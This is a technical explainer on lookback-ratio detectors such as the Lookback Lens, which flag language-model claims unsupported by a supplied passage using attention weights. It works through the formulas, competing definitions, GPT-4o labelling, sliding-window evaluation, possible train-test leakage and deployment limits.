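# Lookback-ratio detectors: finding unsupported claims from where a language model's attention goes

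## Attention, supplied passages and unsupported claims

A lookback-ratio detector is a classifier that estimates whether a supplied document supports what a language model has written about it. It uses attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that set how much each earlier word contributes to the next, whereas other checkers compare the two texts. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to detect answers that get facts wrong even though the model's input contains the right ones.

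A model might be given the passage "The Ellerby footbridge opened in 1974. It replaced a ferry," and asked when the footbridge opened. If it answers, "The footbridge opened in 1974 and cost £2 million," the passage supports the date but not the cost. The passage, the question and any instructions make up the context, which is everything the model receives before it starts to write. The passage is the part that should support the answer.

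### How a transformer writes

These models are transformers, a kind of network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed for machine translation. Chatbots run on a simplified version that only continues text. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule then picks one, which is added to the end of the input for the next round. When the model is about to write "cost", its input is the context plus the words "The footbridge opened in 1974 and". Because the model's own words become part of its input, later tokens can build on a detail it invented.

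A language model passes its input through a stack of layers to produce a prediction. Each token position has a vector, a long list of numbers, and in every layer the attention heads and a feed-forward network add to it. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the Meta model whose answers Chuang and colleagues used to train their detector, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in all.

A head brings in content from other positions. For the current position *i* it computes a score *s* for each available position *j*, by comparing a "query" vector from *i* with a "key" vector from *j*. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights:

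$$a_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{i,k}}}$$

For three positions with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights are never negative and always sum to 1, so a head can put more weight on one stretch of text only by putting less on another. The sum in the formula stops at position *i*, so a token receives content only from itself and earlier tokens. A head's attention mass on a stretch of text is the sum of its weights over that stretch. If a head's mass on the context is 0.7 just before the model writes "cost", its mass on the answer so far is 0.3.

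The head then multiplies each position's value vector by its weight and adds the results. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that the weights alone don't reflect the size of these vectors, so a large weight on a small vector may change the sum very little.

Some heads copy words more or less directly. Ferrando and colleagues describe how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Heads in the later layers attend to the names and copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence, while other heads direct their attention away from the repeated "John". A similar operation could copy "1974" from the passage into the answer about the bridge.

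### What the feed-forward layers add

The feed-forward network in each layer processes every position separately, so it cannot fetch anything from elsewhere in the text. It can add information that training stored in the model's weights, which is called parametric knowledge to distinguish it from the contents of the passage. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectured what has become the usual picture, that each unit in the layer responds to some pattern in the text by promoting the tokens that tend to follow it. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) (MLP is another name for a feed-forward network) counts the probing and editing experiments since then as strong evidence that these layers store facts.

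Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how a stored fact reaches the output. They took about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. Then they switched off parts of the network. Blocking the last position's attention to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Facts about the subject came mainly from early feed-forward layers, but attention heads in higher layers usually picked out the right fact. Those heads often stored subject–fact pairs in their own parameters.

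So it is only roughly right that attention heads retrieve information from the text while feed-forward layers supply stored facts, and this division may vary between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models fitted this division, but in models built on Alibaba's Qwen the earliest attention layers contributed more to factual recall than the feed-forward layers did. Severing those attention layers had only a small effect in one Qwen experiment, and Choe and colleagues needed a stronger intervention, zeroing the layers' outputs, to confirm the result.

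This matters for any detector built on attention, because a head may attend strongly to the words "Ellerby footbridge" in the context and use them to retrieve a stored fact, without drawing on anything the passage states about the bridge. The figure of £2 million could come from such a fact or from a common pattern in language, since sentences about new bridges often go on to give a price, and the wording of the answer does not show which.

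### Contextual hallucinations

A contextual hallucination is a statement in the output that the supplied passage contradicts or does not support, whether or not the statement is true. "Cost £2 million" is one. Chuang and colleagues chose the term to separate such errors from those a model makes without a passage. If the user had asked about the bridge without supplying any text and the model had answered "1981", that would be a failure of parametric knowledge. Catching it would require an outside source, whereas a contextual hallucination can be caught by checking the output against the passage.

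The most familiar setting is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a document collection for text relevant to the user's question and adds it to the model's context. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) introduced the method to combine the knowledge stored in a model's parameters with an external store that people can inspect and replace.

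Good retrieval reduces errors but does not eliminate them. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) studies cases in which the retrieved text is accurate and relevant but the answer still departs from it. The largest early collection of such cases is *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which contains nearly 18,000 responses from six 2023 models. Annotators marked every unsupported span and found at least one in 43.1% of the responses. Newer models have changed the rates, but Vectara's *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) still described such hallucinations as frequent in leading systems.

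An unsupported statement can be an addition, which introduces something the passage does not mention, like the cost of the bridge, or a contradiction, which conflicts with something it does mention, as "opened in 1947" would. Niu and colleagues found additions considerably more common, especially in question answering. In one of their examples of a contradiction, the source recommended 3D ultrasound scans between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and gave 24 to 30 weeks as the range for the best pictures. The model's answer gave the wider range for the best pictures, so it was wrong even though every number in it appears in the source.

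The older names for the two kinds come from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which calls misuse of material in the document "intrinsic" and material from outside it "extrinsic". These names can confuse readers of the later literature, because *HalluLens* (2025) redefines an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the model's training data. The terms "addition" and "contradiction" avoid this confusion.

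Either kind can be true. If the town's accounts show that the Ellerby footbridge did cost £2 million, the model's sentence is true but still a contextual hallucination, because a reader could not confirm it from the passage alone. Maynez and colleagues found a real example in a summary of a news article about a candidate for mayor of London. The summary correctly dated the election to 2016, but the article never gave the year. A true statement can even contradict its passage. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the passage dates Google's founding to 2001, and the model correctly answers 1998.

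Researchers disagree about how to treat details that are true but missing from the source. Maynez and colleagues thought them acceptable if they made a summary better, though the same study found that over 90% of additions were wrong. Niu and colleagues were stricter. They counted unmentioned details as hallucinations even where they might be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards, because models often get detailed facts wrong and stored knowledge goes out of date. They tagged the possibly true ones separately so that others could apply a looser rule. Chuang and colleagues were strict as well. Their labelling instructions count any information absent from the document as false, so a detector trained on those labels learns to look for missing support, which is different from checking whether a claim is true.

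### Turning measurements into a verdict

The Lookback Lens uses logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers there is. It takes a list of measurements of one item, multiplies each by its own coefficient, and adds the results together with a constant to get a total *z*. It then converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A total of 2.2 becomes a probability of 0.90, a total of 0 becomes 0.50, and a total of −2.2 becomes 0.10. Training finds coefficients that bring these probabilities close to the labels on a set of examples. A higher measurement raises the probability if its coefficient is positive and lowers it if the coefficient is negative.

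Suppose such a classifier gives each of five spans, or stretches of output, a probability of being unsupported. The two unsupported spans get 0.9 and 0.4, and the three supported ones get 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. To act on these probabilities, someone has to choose a threshold and flag every span at or above it. Precision is the share of flagged spans that are unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported spans that are flagged. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

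| Threshold | Spans flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The same five scores look mediocre or quite good depending on the threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random unsupported item as more suspicious than a random supported one. The two unsupported and three supported spans here form six pairs. The unsupported span at 0.9 outranks all three supported spans, and the one at 0.4 outranks two of them, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Papers often multiply the figure by 100, as Chuang and colleagues do.

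A detector can have high recall but poor precision. When Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4-turbo to compare responses with their sources and flag those containing hallucinations, it caught 97.9% of them, but only 46.9% of its flags were correct. Its F1 was 63.4 out of 100. F1 also depends on how common hallucinations are. Across the whole RAGTruth collection, where 43.1% of responses contain them, flagging every response would give an F1 of about 60 but an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level. The GPT-4-turbo result comes from a separate test portion with its own mix of responses, so the two F1 figures are not directly comparable. Comparing an F1 from one study with an AUROC from another therefore reveals very little about which detector is better.

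### The basic idea of the detector

Chuang and colleagues hypothesized that contextual hallucinations are related to how much a model attends to the context compared with its own output so far. The Lookback Lens measures this balance as a "lookback ratio" for each attention head as the model writes. It averages each head's ratios over a span and gives these averages, 1,024 of them for Llama-2-7B-Chat, to a logistic regression. The regression has learned from labelled examples how much each head matters and in which direction, and it outputs a probability that the passage supports the span. In the answer about the bridge, the hope is that the ratios for "1974" and "£2 million" differ enough for the classifier to separate them. The classifier has no access to the words, so it cannot detect that the passage contains no price. It can flag "£2 million" only if the ratios for that span resemble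 those for unsupported spans in its training data.

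## How the lookback ratio is calculated

The lookback ratio compares the weight a head gives to an average context token with the weight it gives to an average token of the answer so far. Suppose the context has *N* tokens and the model is about to write token *t* of its answer, so *t* − 1 generated tokens already follow the context. For head *h* in layer *l*, Chuang and colleagues take two averages:

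$$C = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_N}{N}$$

$$G = \frac{a_{N+1} + a_{N+2} + \dots + a_{N+t-1}}{t-1}$$

Each *a* is the attention weight that the head gives to one token at that step. *C* is the average over the context and *G* the average over the generated tokens. The lookback ratio is the first average divided by the sum of both:

$$\text{LR}_t^{l,h} = \frac{C}{C + G}$$

The lookback ratio lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 for an attention head that gives no weight to the context and 1 for a head that gives no weight to the answer so far.

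### An average per token, not a share of attention

Written descriptions of the lookback ratio often leave out the averaging. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025), which restates the method as background to its own detector, calls the lookback ratio a ratio of "aggregated attention", although its formula also uses averages. Someone who read only that description might think the ratio is the head's attention mass on the context. The averaging is deliberate. Chuang's doctoral thesis, *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), repeats the formulas unchanged and labels the two steps "average over X" and "average over Y" in a diagram.

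The difference is easiest to see in a head that spreads its attention evenly. Every token gets the same weight, so the two averages are equal and the ratio is 0.5 regardless of the texts' lengths, but the attention mass on the context depends entirely on length. With 400 context tokens and 20 generated ones, the context gets 400/420 of the weight, or 0.95. After 200 generated tokens, its share falls to 0.67.

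Suppose a head puts a mass of 0.6 on the context and 0.4 on the answer so far. With 400 context tokens and 20 generated tokens, the average context token gets 0.6/400 = 0.0015 and the average generated token gets 0.4/20 = 0.02. The ratio is 0.0015/(0.0015 + 0.02), or about 0.07. If the answer grows to 200 tokens and the masses stay the same, the average generated token gets 0.002 and the ratio rises to about 0.43. If the context is also 1,600 tokens instead of 400, the ratio is about 0.16.

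| Context tokens | Generated tokens | Mass on context | Mass if attention were even | Lookback ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 400 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 1,600 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.16 |

The ratio exceeds 0.5 only when the mass on the context exceeds what an even spread would put there. Writing *m* for that mass, a little algebra gives the exact relation:

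$$\frac{\text{LR}}{1-\text{LR}} = \frac{m}{1-m} \times \frac{t-1}{N}$$

The left side is the lookback ratio expressed as odds. If the mass stays fixed, doubling the answer's length doubles these odds, and doubling the context's length halves them.

A low ratio means that the average generated token gets much more attention than the average context token. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a later attention-based detector, instead explains a low ratio as most of the attention being on the answer. But in the first row of the table, the ratio is 0.07 even though 60% of the attention is on the context. A low ratio is hard to avoid early in an answer. When a single generated token follows 400 context tokens, a head must put more than 99.75% of its attention on the context to get a ratio over 0.5.

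Averaging adjusts for the difference in length between the context and the answer. The context is usually much longer, at least at first, so judged by total attention weight alone, a head that spreads its attention evenly would look strongly tied to the context at the start and less so with every token. Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) use the sum of the weights on the passage as one of their features in *AggTruth*, another later detector, and note that it tends to shrink as the answer grows. The lookback ratio cancels this dilution exactly for a head that spreads its attention evenly, but it overcorrects for a head that always gives fixed shares of its attention to particular positions. For example, a head that always puts 0.6 on the first token of the prompt and 0.4 on the latest token of the answer would produce the first two rows of the table, where the ratio climbs from 0.07 to 0.43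 although the head still divides its attention in the same way.

### What counts as context

Detectors usually count the whole prompt as context, including the question and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which come before the user's message). Matys and colleagues say the Lookback Lens does this, and they suspect that doing so makes the detector less robust when the input changes.

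Counting the whole prompt as context can lower the ratio even when the head attends to the passage exactly as before. Suppose the prompt in the second row of the table also had 200 tokens of standing instructions, to which the head gives no weight. The context would then have 600 tokens, the average weight per context token would drop from 0.0015 to 0.001, and the ratio would fall from 0.43 to 0.33. In a chat, the whole-prompt rule also counts the assistant's earlier replies as context, so a claim that the model invented one turn ago would count as context along with the document it misreported.

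The alternative is to average over the passage alone. Suppose that the 400 context tokens consist of 100 tokens of question and instructions and 300 tokens of passage, and that two heads divide their attention as follows:

| | Mass on question and instructions | Mass on passage | Mass on 200 generated tokens | Ratio, whole prompt | Ratio, passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
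| Head B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The two heads have identical lookback ratios when the whole prompt counts as context, and clearly different ones when only the passage does. But the narrower definition requires a record of where the passage begins and ends, and it excludes part of the attention from the calculation (40% for head A).

*Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) avoids the choice by allowing more than two segments. It averages the weights within each segment and divides each average by the sum of the averages. With question and instructions, passage, and answer as the three segments, head A gets 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, and head B gets 0.21, 0.36 and 0.43. If attention were spread evenly, each segment would get a third. With only two segments, context and answer, the context's value is the original ratio.

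Even a passage-only ratio counts attention to every part of the passage equally. In the question-answering data that Chuang and colleagues used, each question came with three documents, and only the middle one contained the answer. Attention weight on either irrelevant document raises the ratio as much as the same weight on the relevant one. Within the relevant document, weight on the sentence with the answer counts no more than weight on any other sentence.

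### The first token

The ratio is undefined at the first generated token because there are no earlier answer tokens to average over, and the second formula divides by *t* − 1, which is zero. Implementers must therefore choose a value for the missing average. Bar-Shalom and colleagues set it to zero. Since all the attention at that step is on the context, the ratio is then exactly 1 for every head, regardless of what the model is about to write.

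The first token's ratio of 1 doesn't measure support, but it can dominate the average over a short span. For the head with a context mass of 0.6 and 400 context tokens, the ratio is 0.004 at the second token and rises to 0.026 at the eighth. The average over the first eight tokens is still 0.14 because the first ratio is 1. Moving the window along by one token drops the average to 0.02. Leaving out the first token would avoid this jump, but that token would then go unmeasured. This matters most for short answers. If the reply to a question about the Ellerby footbridge is just "1974", the first token may be a large part of what there is to check.

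### Which attention belongs to which token

A model computes its attention before the selection rule picks the next token. In "The footbridge opened in 1974 and cost £", the attention weights at "cost" would have been the same if the rule had picked "nothing" instead of "£".

Chuang and colleagues' formulas assign these weights to "£", the token that the weights helped to produce. Bar-Shalom and colleagues do the same, and say explicitly that the weights come from the preceding position. Matys and colleagues object that each token then carries its predecessor's measurements, because a token affects the attention only once it is in the text. They propose to describe token *t* by the attention from the following step, when the model is generating token *t* + 1. For "£", these are the weights computed at its own position while the model predicts "2". *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*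 also takes the weights from the token's own position, but its definition averages over earlier output only, which excludes the token's attention to itself.

Matys and colleagues offer their alignment as a hypothesis, and each alignment has an advantage. The attention that produced "£" is the natural place to check whether the model drew on the passage before it started to name a price. However, this attention is the same whichever token the model then chooses. The attention at "£" does depend on the choice, but the model is already using it to predict the next token. When the selection rule always takes the most probable token, the earlier computation determines the choice, so the first alignment loses less information than it does when the rule picks at random.

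Chuang and colleagues also encountered this when they used the detector to steer a model's writing. All candidates for the next token share one attention pattern, so the detector could not rank single tokens, and they used it to rank candidate chunks of several tokens instead. Under their alignment, the first token of each chunk still does not help distinguish the chunks, because they all continue the same text.

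The two alignments nearly agree for a long span. For an eight-token window, each uses eight attention patterns, and seven of them are the same. For a one-token span, they share none. They also differ at the ends of an answer. The later alignment has no gap at the first token, because by the next step there is one generated token to average over. It has a gap at the last token instead if the model stops at a length limit, which Chuang and colleagues set at 256 tokens. When the model finishes normally, the extra step that produces the end marker supplies the last token's weights.

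### Other formulas under the same name

Papers don't all use the same numerator, so their ratios may not be directly comparable. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) describes the Lookback Lens with the average for the generated text in the numerator. A ratio of 0.07 under the original definition becomes 0.93, and a high value now means heavy attention to the answer. The paper's discussion uses this version and links an increased ratio to hallucination.

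Replacing the ratio with one minus the ratio doesn't change the predictions of a classifier trained from scratch on the reversed numbers, because the coefficients change sign and the constant shifts to compensate. A classifier whose coefficients were fitted to the original ratios would not work properly on the reversed ones. The reversal also changes how charts should be read, since high values now mean what low values meant before.

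Binkowski and colleagues' printed formula also changes how the average for the generated text is calculated. It divides the attention weight on that text by the length of the finished response, while the original divides by the number of tokens written so far. For example, a token might have 20 generated tokens before it in an answer that ends up 200 tokens long, with weights again of 0.6 on a 400-token context and 0.4 on the generated text. The average for the generated text is then 0.4/200 = 0.002 instead of 0.4/20 = 0.02, and the reversed ratio is 0.57 instead of 0.93. The two versions converge towards the end of the answer, but a detector running while the model writes could not use Binkowski and colleagues' version, because the final length is not yet known.

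*What are Models Thinking about?* (2025) uses the name for yet another quantity, the proportion of a token's attention that goes to previous tokens. These include the model's own output as well as the prompt, so a head that attended only to text the model had invented could score as high as one that attended only to the passage in the prompt.

### From separate ratios to one verdict

So far there is one ratio per head per step. Chuang and colleagues put the ratios of all heads at a step into a single list, the feature vector:

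$$\mathbf{v}_t = [\text{LR}_t^{1,1}, \text{LR}_t^{1,2}, \ldots, \text{LR}_t^{L,H}]$$

*L* is the number of layers and *H* is the number of heads in each layer. The list has 1,024 entries for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1,600 for the 13B version. By comparison, the 7B model's vector at each position in a single layer has 4,096 numbers. Each entry in the list always refers to the same head, so the classifier can learn a separate coefficient for each head.

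A list from one model therefore doesn't fit a classifier built for a model with a different number of heads. In one comparison, Bar-Shalom and colleagues pad the shorter lists with zeros until all have the same length. Even then, the same position in two models' lists doesn't correspond to the same head, and an added zero is identical to the ratio of a head that gives the context no weight.

To judge a span of *T* tokens, the detector averages the feature vectors of its tokens, entry by entry:

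$$\bar{\mathbf{v}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=t}^{t+T-1}\mathbf{v}_k$$

If a model had only two heads and the span "£2 million" took three tokens, the first head's ratios might be 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and the second head's 0.60, 0.50 and 0.70. Averaging each head's ratios over the three tokens would give the vector [0.20, 0.60]. The vector has one entry per head, so its size doesn't depend on the span's length. When they have no annotated spans, Chuang and colleagues mostly use windows of eight tokens. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), which uses the Lookback Lens as a baseline, averages over the whole final sentence of a text.

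Averaging over a window discards the order of the ratios and dilutes brief changes. If a head's ratio is 0.4 throughout an eight-token window except at one wrong digit, where it drops to 0, its average falls only to 0.35. A detector that works on windows has to detect a shift of that size, or combine smaller shifts across many heads.

The averaged vector then goes into the logistic regression. Chuang and colleagues label supported spans 1 and hallucinated spans 0, so the output is the estimated probability that a span is supported. With made-up coefficients of 4 for the first head and −3 for the second, and a constant of 0.5, the total for "£2 million" is 0.8 − 1.8 + 0.5 = −0.5. That converts to a probability of 0.38, which leans towards unsupported.

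## Training and running the detector

The Lookback Lens needs examples of supported and unsupported text before it can judge anything. Chuang and colleagues produced the examples and fitted the classifier in five steps:

1. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 1,000 news articles to summarize and 2,655 questions to answer from documents. The articles came from CNN/DM, a collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories, and the questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The model wrote greedily, which means that it always took the most probable next token.
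2. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare each response with its source and list the phrases that the source did not support.
3. They cut the responses into spans and labelled each span 1 if it was free of unsupported phrases and 0 if it was not.
4. They averaged each head's lookback ratios over each span, which gave a list of 1,024 numbers per span.
5. They fitted a logistic regression to these lists and labels.

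Llama-2's weights stay fixed throughout. Chuang and colleagues released their code with the computed ratios and labels, so anyone can refit the classifier without running Llama-2 or paying for GPT-4o. The published command for labelling the CNN/DM summaries names a reference file from XSum, a different news collection, so anyone repeating the labelling may want to check that file name. The mistake is presumably only in the instructions, because GPT-4o accepted about half the summaries and would have rejected nearly all of them if it had compared them with the wrong articles.

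### Why the model writes its own training data

An existing dataset, HaluEval, could have replaced the first two steps. It contains human-annotated correct responses and hallucinated ones that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, was asked to write. Chuang and colleagues rejected it because a classifier could do well by learning to recognize who wrote a response rather than whether the response was supported. They had Llama-2 write all the responses instead, so the classifier can't infer the label from authorship.

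Chuang and colleagues also argued that attention weights mean more when the model is producing its own text. Getting Llama-2's weights for a sentence by GPT-3.5 requires teacher forcing, which means feeding Llama-2 the sentence token by token, whether or not it would have chosen those tokens. Llama-2 might have given "£" a probability near zero, and its attention at that step would then reflect its prediction of some other word. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it, and they made an exception when they compared two models. To get ratios for identical text, they ran the 13B version of Llama-2 on answers that the 7B version had written.

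Training a detector on a model's own mistakes works only if the model makes enough of them. Matys and colleagues used much the same method with four models, and by their labels Llama-2-7B-Chat made errors in about 256 of 1,000 CNN/DM summaries, while Google's Gemma 2 9B made errors in about 74. A more reliable model needs more prompts to produce the same number of bad examples. Each new model also needs its own labelled set, because heads in different models don't correspond. RAGTruth has labels for only some of the models Bar-Shalom and colleagues studied, so they labelled the other models' outputs with Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

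### How good the labels are

GPT-4o received the source, the response, and either a reference summary or a list of accepted answers. It was instructed to write an explanation, then give a verdict on the whole response, and then, if the verdict was "false", list the exact unsupported phrases. Chuang and colleagues report a cost of about $12 for the summaries and $16 for the answers, or less than one cent per response.

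Three people reviewed each of 70 summaries and 50 answers to check GPT-4o's judgments. The majority agreed with GPT-4o on 68 of the summaries (97%) and 47 of the answers (94%). With samples this small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 90% to 99% for summaries and from 84% to 98% for answers.

These figures are weaker evidence of the training labels' quality than they seem. The raters saw GPT-4o's judgment and said whether it was accurate, which makes agreement more likely than if they had judged the response independently. They gave a single yes or no per response, so the check did not measure how precisely GPT-4o had marked the start and end of each unsupported phrase, and the classifier trains on those boundaries. The 70 summaries also came from XSum, whereas the training summaries came from CNN/DM.

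Matys and colleagues had an expert annotate 75 samples and compared the result with GPT-4o's labels. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.7. Kappa corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that two annotators would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

They don't specify whether they counted tokens or whole responses, which affects what 0.7 means. If they counted responses and each annotator found errors in half of them, chance agreement would be 50% and actual agreement would be 85%. If they counted tokens and each annotator marked 10% of them, chance agreement would be 82% and actual agreement would be about 95%. Most of that agreement would come from tokens that neither annotator marked, and the expert would have marked only about 73% of the tokens that GPT-4o marked.

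The two teams' labels also give very different pictures of the same model. Both had GPT-4o judge responses by Llama-2-7B-Chat, and these are the shares that it accepted:

| Dataset | Chuang and colleagues | Matys and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM summaries | 49.6% | 74.4% |
| XSum summaries | 49.0% | 63.2% |
| Natural Questions answers | 67.8% | 54.9% |

Llama-2 does better at answering questions than at summarizing in the first column, and worse in the second. The teams used different prompts and, for the questions at least, a different number of examples, so Llama-2 may really have made different mistakes. GPT-4o may also have been stricter in one project than in the other, and we can't tell from the percentages how much each contributed. Both teams used GPT-4o's labels for testing as well as training, so each team's detection scores measure agreement with GPT-4o under one set of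 instructions.

### Cutting the responses into spans

Chuang and colleagues cut the responses into spans in two ways. One uses predefined spans, which follow GPT-4o's marks. Each marked phrase becomes an unsupported span. The supported spans are the text before the first marked phrase, the text after the last one, and whole responses without marks. Text between two marked phrases is left out of the data, even if the source supports it.

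A sliding window ignores the marks when cutting and uses them only for labelling. It takes every run of eight consecutive tokens, moving along one token at a time, and labels a window 0 if it overlaps a marked phrase anywhere. The two methods treat the answer about the Ellerby footbridge very differently. Suppose that GPT-4o marks "£2 million" and that the sentence has eleven tokens, with "£", "2", "million" and the full stop counting as one each:

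| Method | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Predefined | The footbridge opened in 1974 and cost | 1 |
| Predefined | £2 million | 0 |
| Predefined | . | 1 |
| Window | The footbridge opened in 1974 and cost £ | 0 |
| Window | footbridge opened in 1974 and cost £2 | 0 |
| Window | opened in 1974 and cost £2 million | 0 |
| Window | in 1974 and cost £2 million. | 0 |

The predefined spans separate supported text from unsupported text, although one of the supported examples is just a full stop. All four windows count as hallucinated, even though the first contains only one marked token and all four contain the correct date.

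A response of *n* tokens gives *n* − 7 windows. A marked phrase of *k* tokens turns *k* + 7 of them into hallucinated examples, unless the phrase is too close to either end of the response. In a 100-token summary with one five-token error, 5% of the tokens are unsupported, but 12 of the 93 windows (13%) are labelled hallucinated. Labelling errors spread in the same way, so if GPT-4o fails to mark a single wrong digit, up to eight windows get the wrong label.

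A detector in use has no labeled spans, so it has to divide the text into windows or in some other way that doesn't depend on the labels. Using predefined spans makes the experiment cleaner but the task easier, and the spans' unequal lengths may give the classifier a clue unrelated to whether the text is supported.

### Fitting the classifier

Chuang and colleagues used the logistic regression in scikit-learn, a standard Python library, with its default settings except for a limit of 1,000 iterations to make sure that the fit converged. It runs on an ordinary processor. The default settings include an L2 penalty, which discourages large coefficients. Training minimizes

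$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_h w_h^2 + \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i z_i}\right)$$

where $w_h$ is the coefficient of head *h*, $z_i$ is the classifier's total for span *i*, and $y_i$ is 1 for a supported span and −1 for an unsupported one. The second sum is small when the totals have the right signs and are far from zero. The first keeps the classifier from getting there by putting huge coefficients on a few heads. Because the second sum grows with the number of examples, the penalty matters less for thousands of overlapping windows than for a smaller set of predefined spans.

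The penalty also limits the influence of heads whose ratios vary little. A head whose ratio moves between 0.3 and 0.5 can shift the total by 1 with a coefficient of 5, but one that moves between 0.01 and 0.03 needs a coefficient of 50, which is penalized a hundred times as much. Matys and colleagues avoid this by rescaling every feature to a common range. They also give the rarer class more weight, so that the classifier can't do well by calling nearly everything supported. Chuang and colleagues describe neither adjustment.

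### Possible leakage between training and test windows

Chuang and colleagues used two-fold validation to test the detector on the task it was trained on. They trained on one half of the data, tested on the other, swapped the halves and averaged the scores. The way the data is halved matters a great deal for windows, because neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens and so have nearly identical averaged ratios. If individual windows are assigned at random, a window in the middle of a response has a 75% chance of having at least one of its two immediate neighbours in the opposite half. The classifier would then train on near-copies of its test examples. Assigning whole responses to one half or the other prevents this. Cutting an unshuffled list of windows in the middle would mostly prevent it too, because it would split only one response.

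Neither the paper nor the instructions that Chuang and colleagues published with the code specify which they did, but the scores offer some evidence. Chuang and colleagues compared the Lookback Lens with a classifier on the model's hidden states, the vectors that its layers pass on. On questions, the classifier that used layer 28 had a test AUROC of 91.4 on predefined spans and 97.3 on windows, even though windows that mix good and bad text should be harder. When applied to summaries, the same classifier had an AUROC of 57.7 on windows. Leakage would explain this pattern well, because a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has plenty of detail for recognizing a near-copy. Another possible explanation is that windows provide many more training examples. The Lookback Lens's AUROC fell from 91.2 on spans to 87.1 on windows, so it probably gained less from any leakage than the hidden-state classifier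 did.

Matys and colleagues saw something similar when they retrained the Lookback Lens on overlapping windows from Natural Questions. Its AUROC was 0.839 on the training data and 0.833 in five-fold validation, but 0.752 on HotpotQA, another question-answering dataset. The drop could come from leakage in the validation or from the change of dataset. Training on one dataset and testing on another avoids leakage from overlapping windows, so it is a safer way to estimate how the detector would do on new text.

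### Reading the weights while the model writes

In use, the detector computes the ratios at every step, averages them over a window of the last eight tokens and applies the coefficients to get a score. The first full window ends at the eighth token, and each new token completes another. Most tokens therefore fall into eight windows and have eight scores. Whoever deploys the detector has to decide how to combine them, for instance by averaging them or taking the one that most strongly suggests an unsupported claim.

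Training and running the detector require access to the model's attention weights. Commercial services that offer closed models return text and sometimes token probabilities, but not attention weights, so only the provider could run a lookback-ratio detector on those models. A customer could instead feed a closed model's answer to an open-weight model and compute the ratios from that model's attention. This is teacher forcing again, and the ratios would describe the open-weight model's attention as it processes the answer, which may differ from the closed model's attention as it generated the answer.

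Even with an open model, the software that runs it may not return the attention weights. Fast implementations use fused kernels, which are graphics-processor programs that combine several operations into one. FlashAttention, the best known, processes the text in blocks and adds up the weighted value vectors without writing the attention weights to main memory. Matys and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own detector, and it also applies to the lookback ratio. The usual remedy is the plain "eager" implementation, which is slower but returns the weights.

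For a context of 2,000 tokens and an answer of 256, the complete attention matrices of 1,024 heads would take up about 10 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The detector uses only the steps at which the model writes the answer, so a fused kernel can process the prompt as usual. At each step, a head's ratio can be calculated from its attention mass *m* on the context and the lengths of the context and the answer. The detector therefore needs to store only one number per head per step, or about half a megabyte for the whole answer.

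In principle, a fused kernel could supply *m* without storing any weights. By the softmax formula, *m* is the context's part of the sum of exponentiated scores divided by the whole sum:

$$m = \frac{\sum_{j \le N} e^{s_j}}{\sum_{j \le N+t-1} e^{s_j}}$$

The kernel already has to compute the full sum, so it would only need to handle the context and the answer as separate blocks and return the sum for each.

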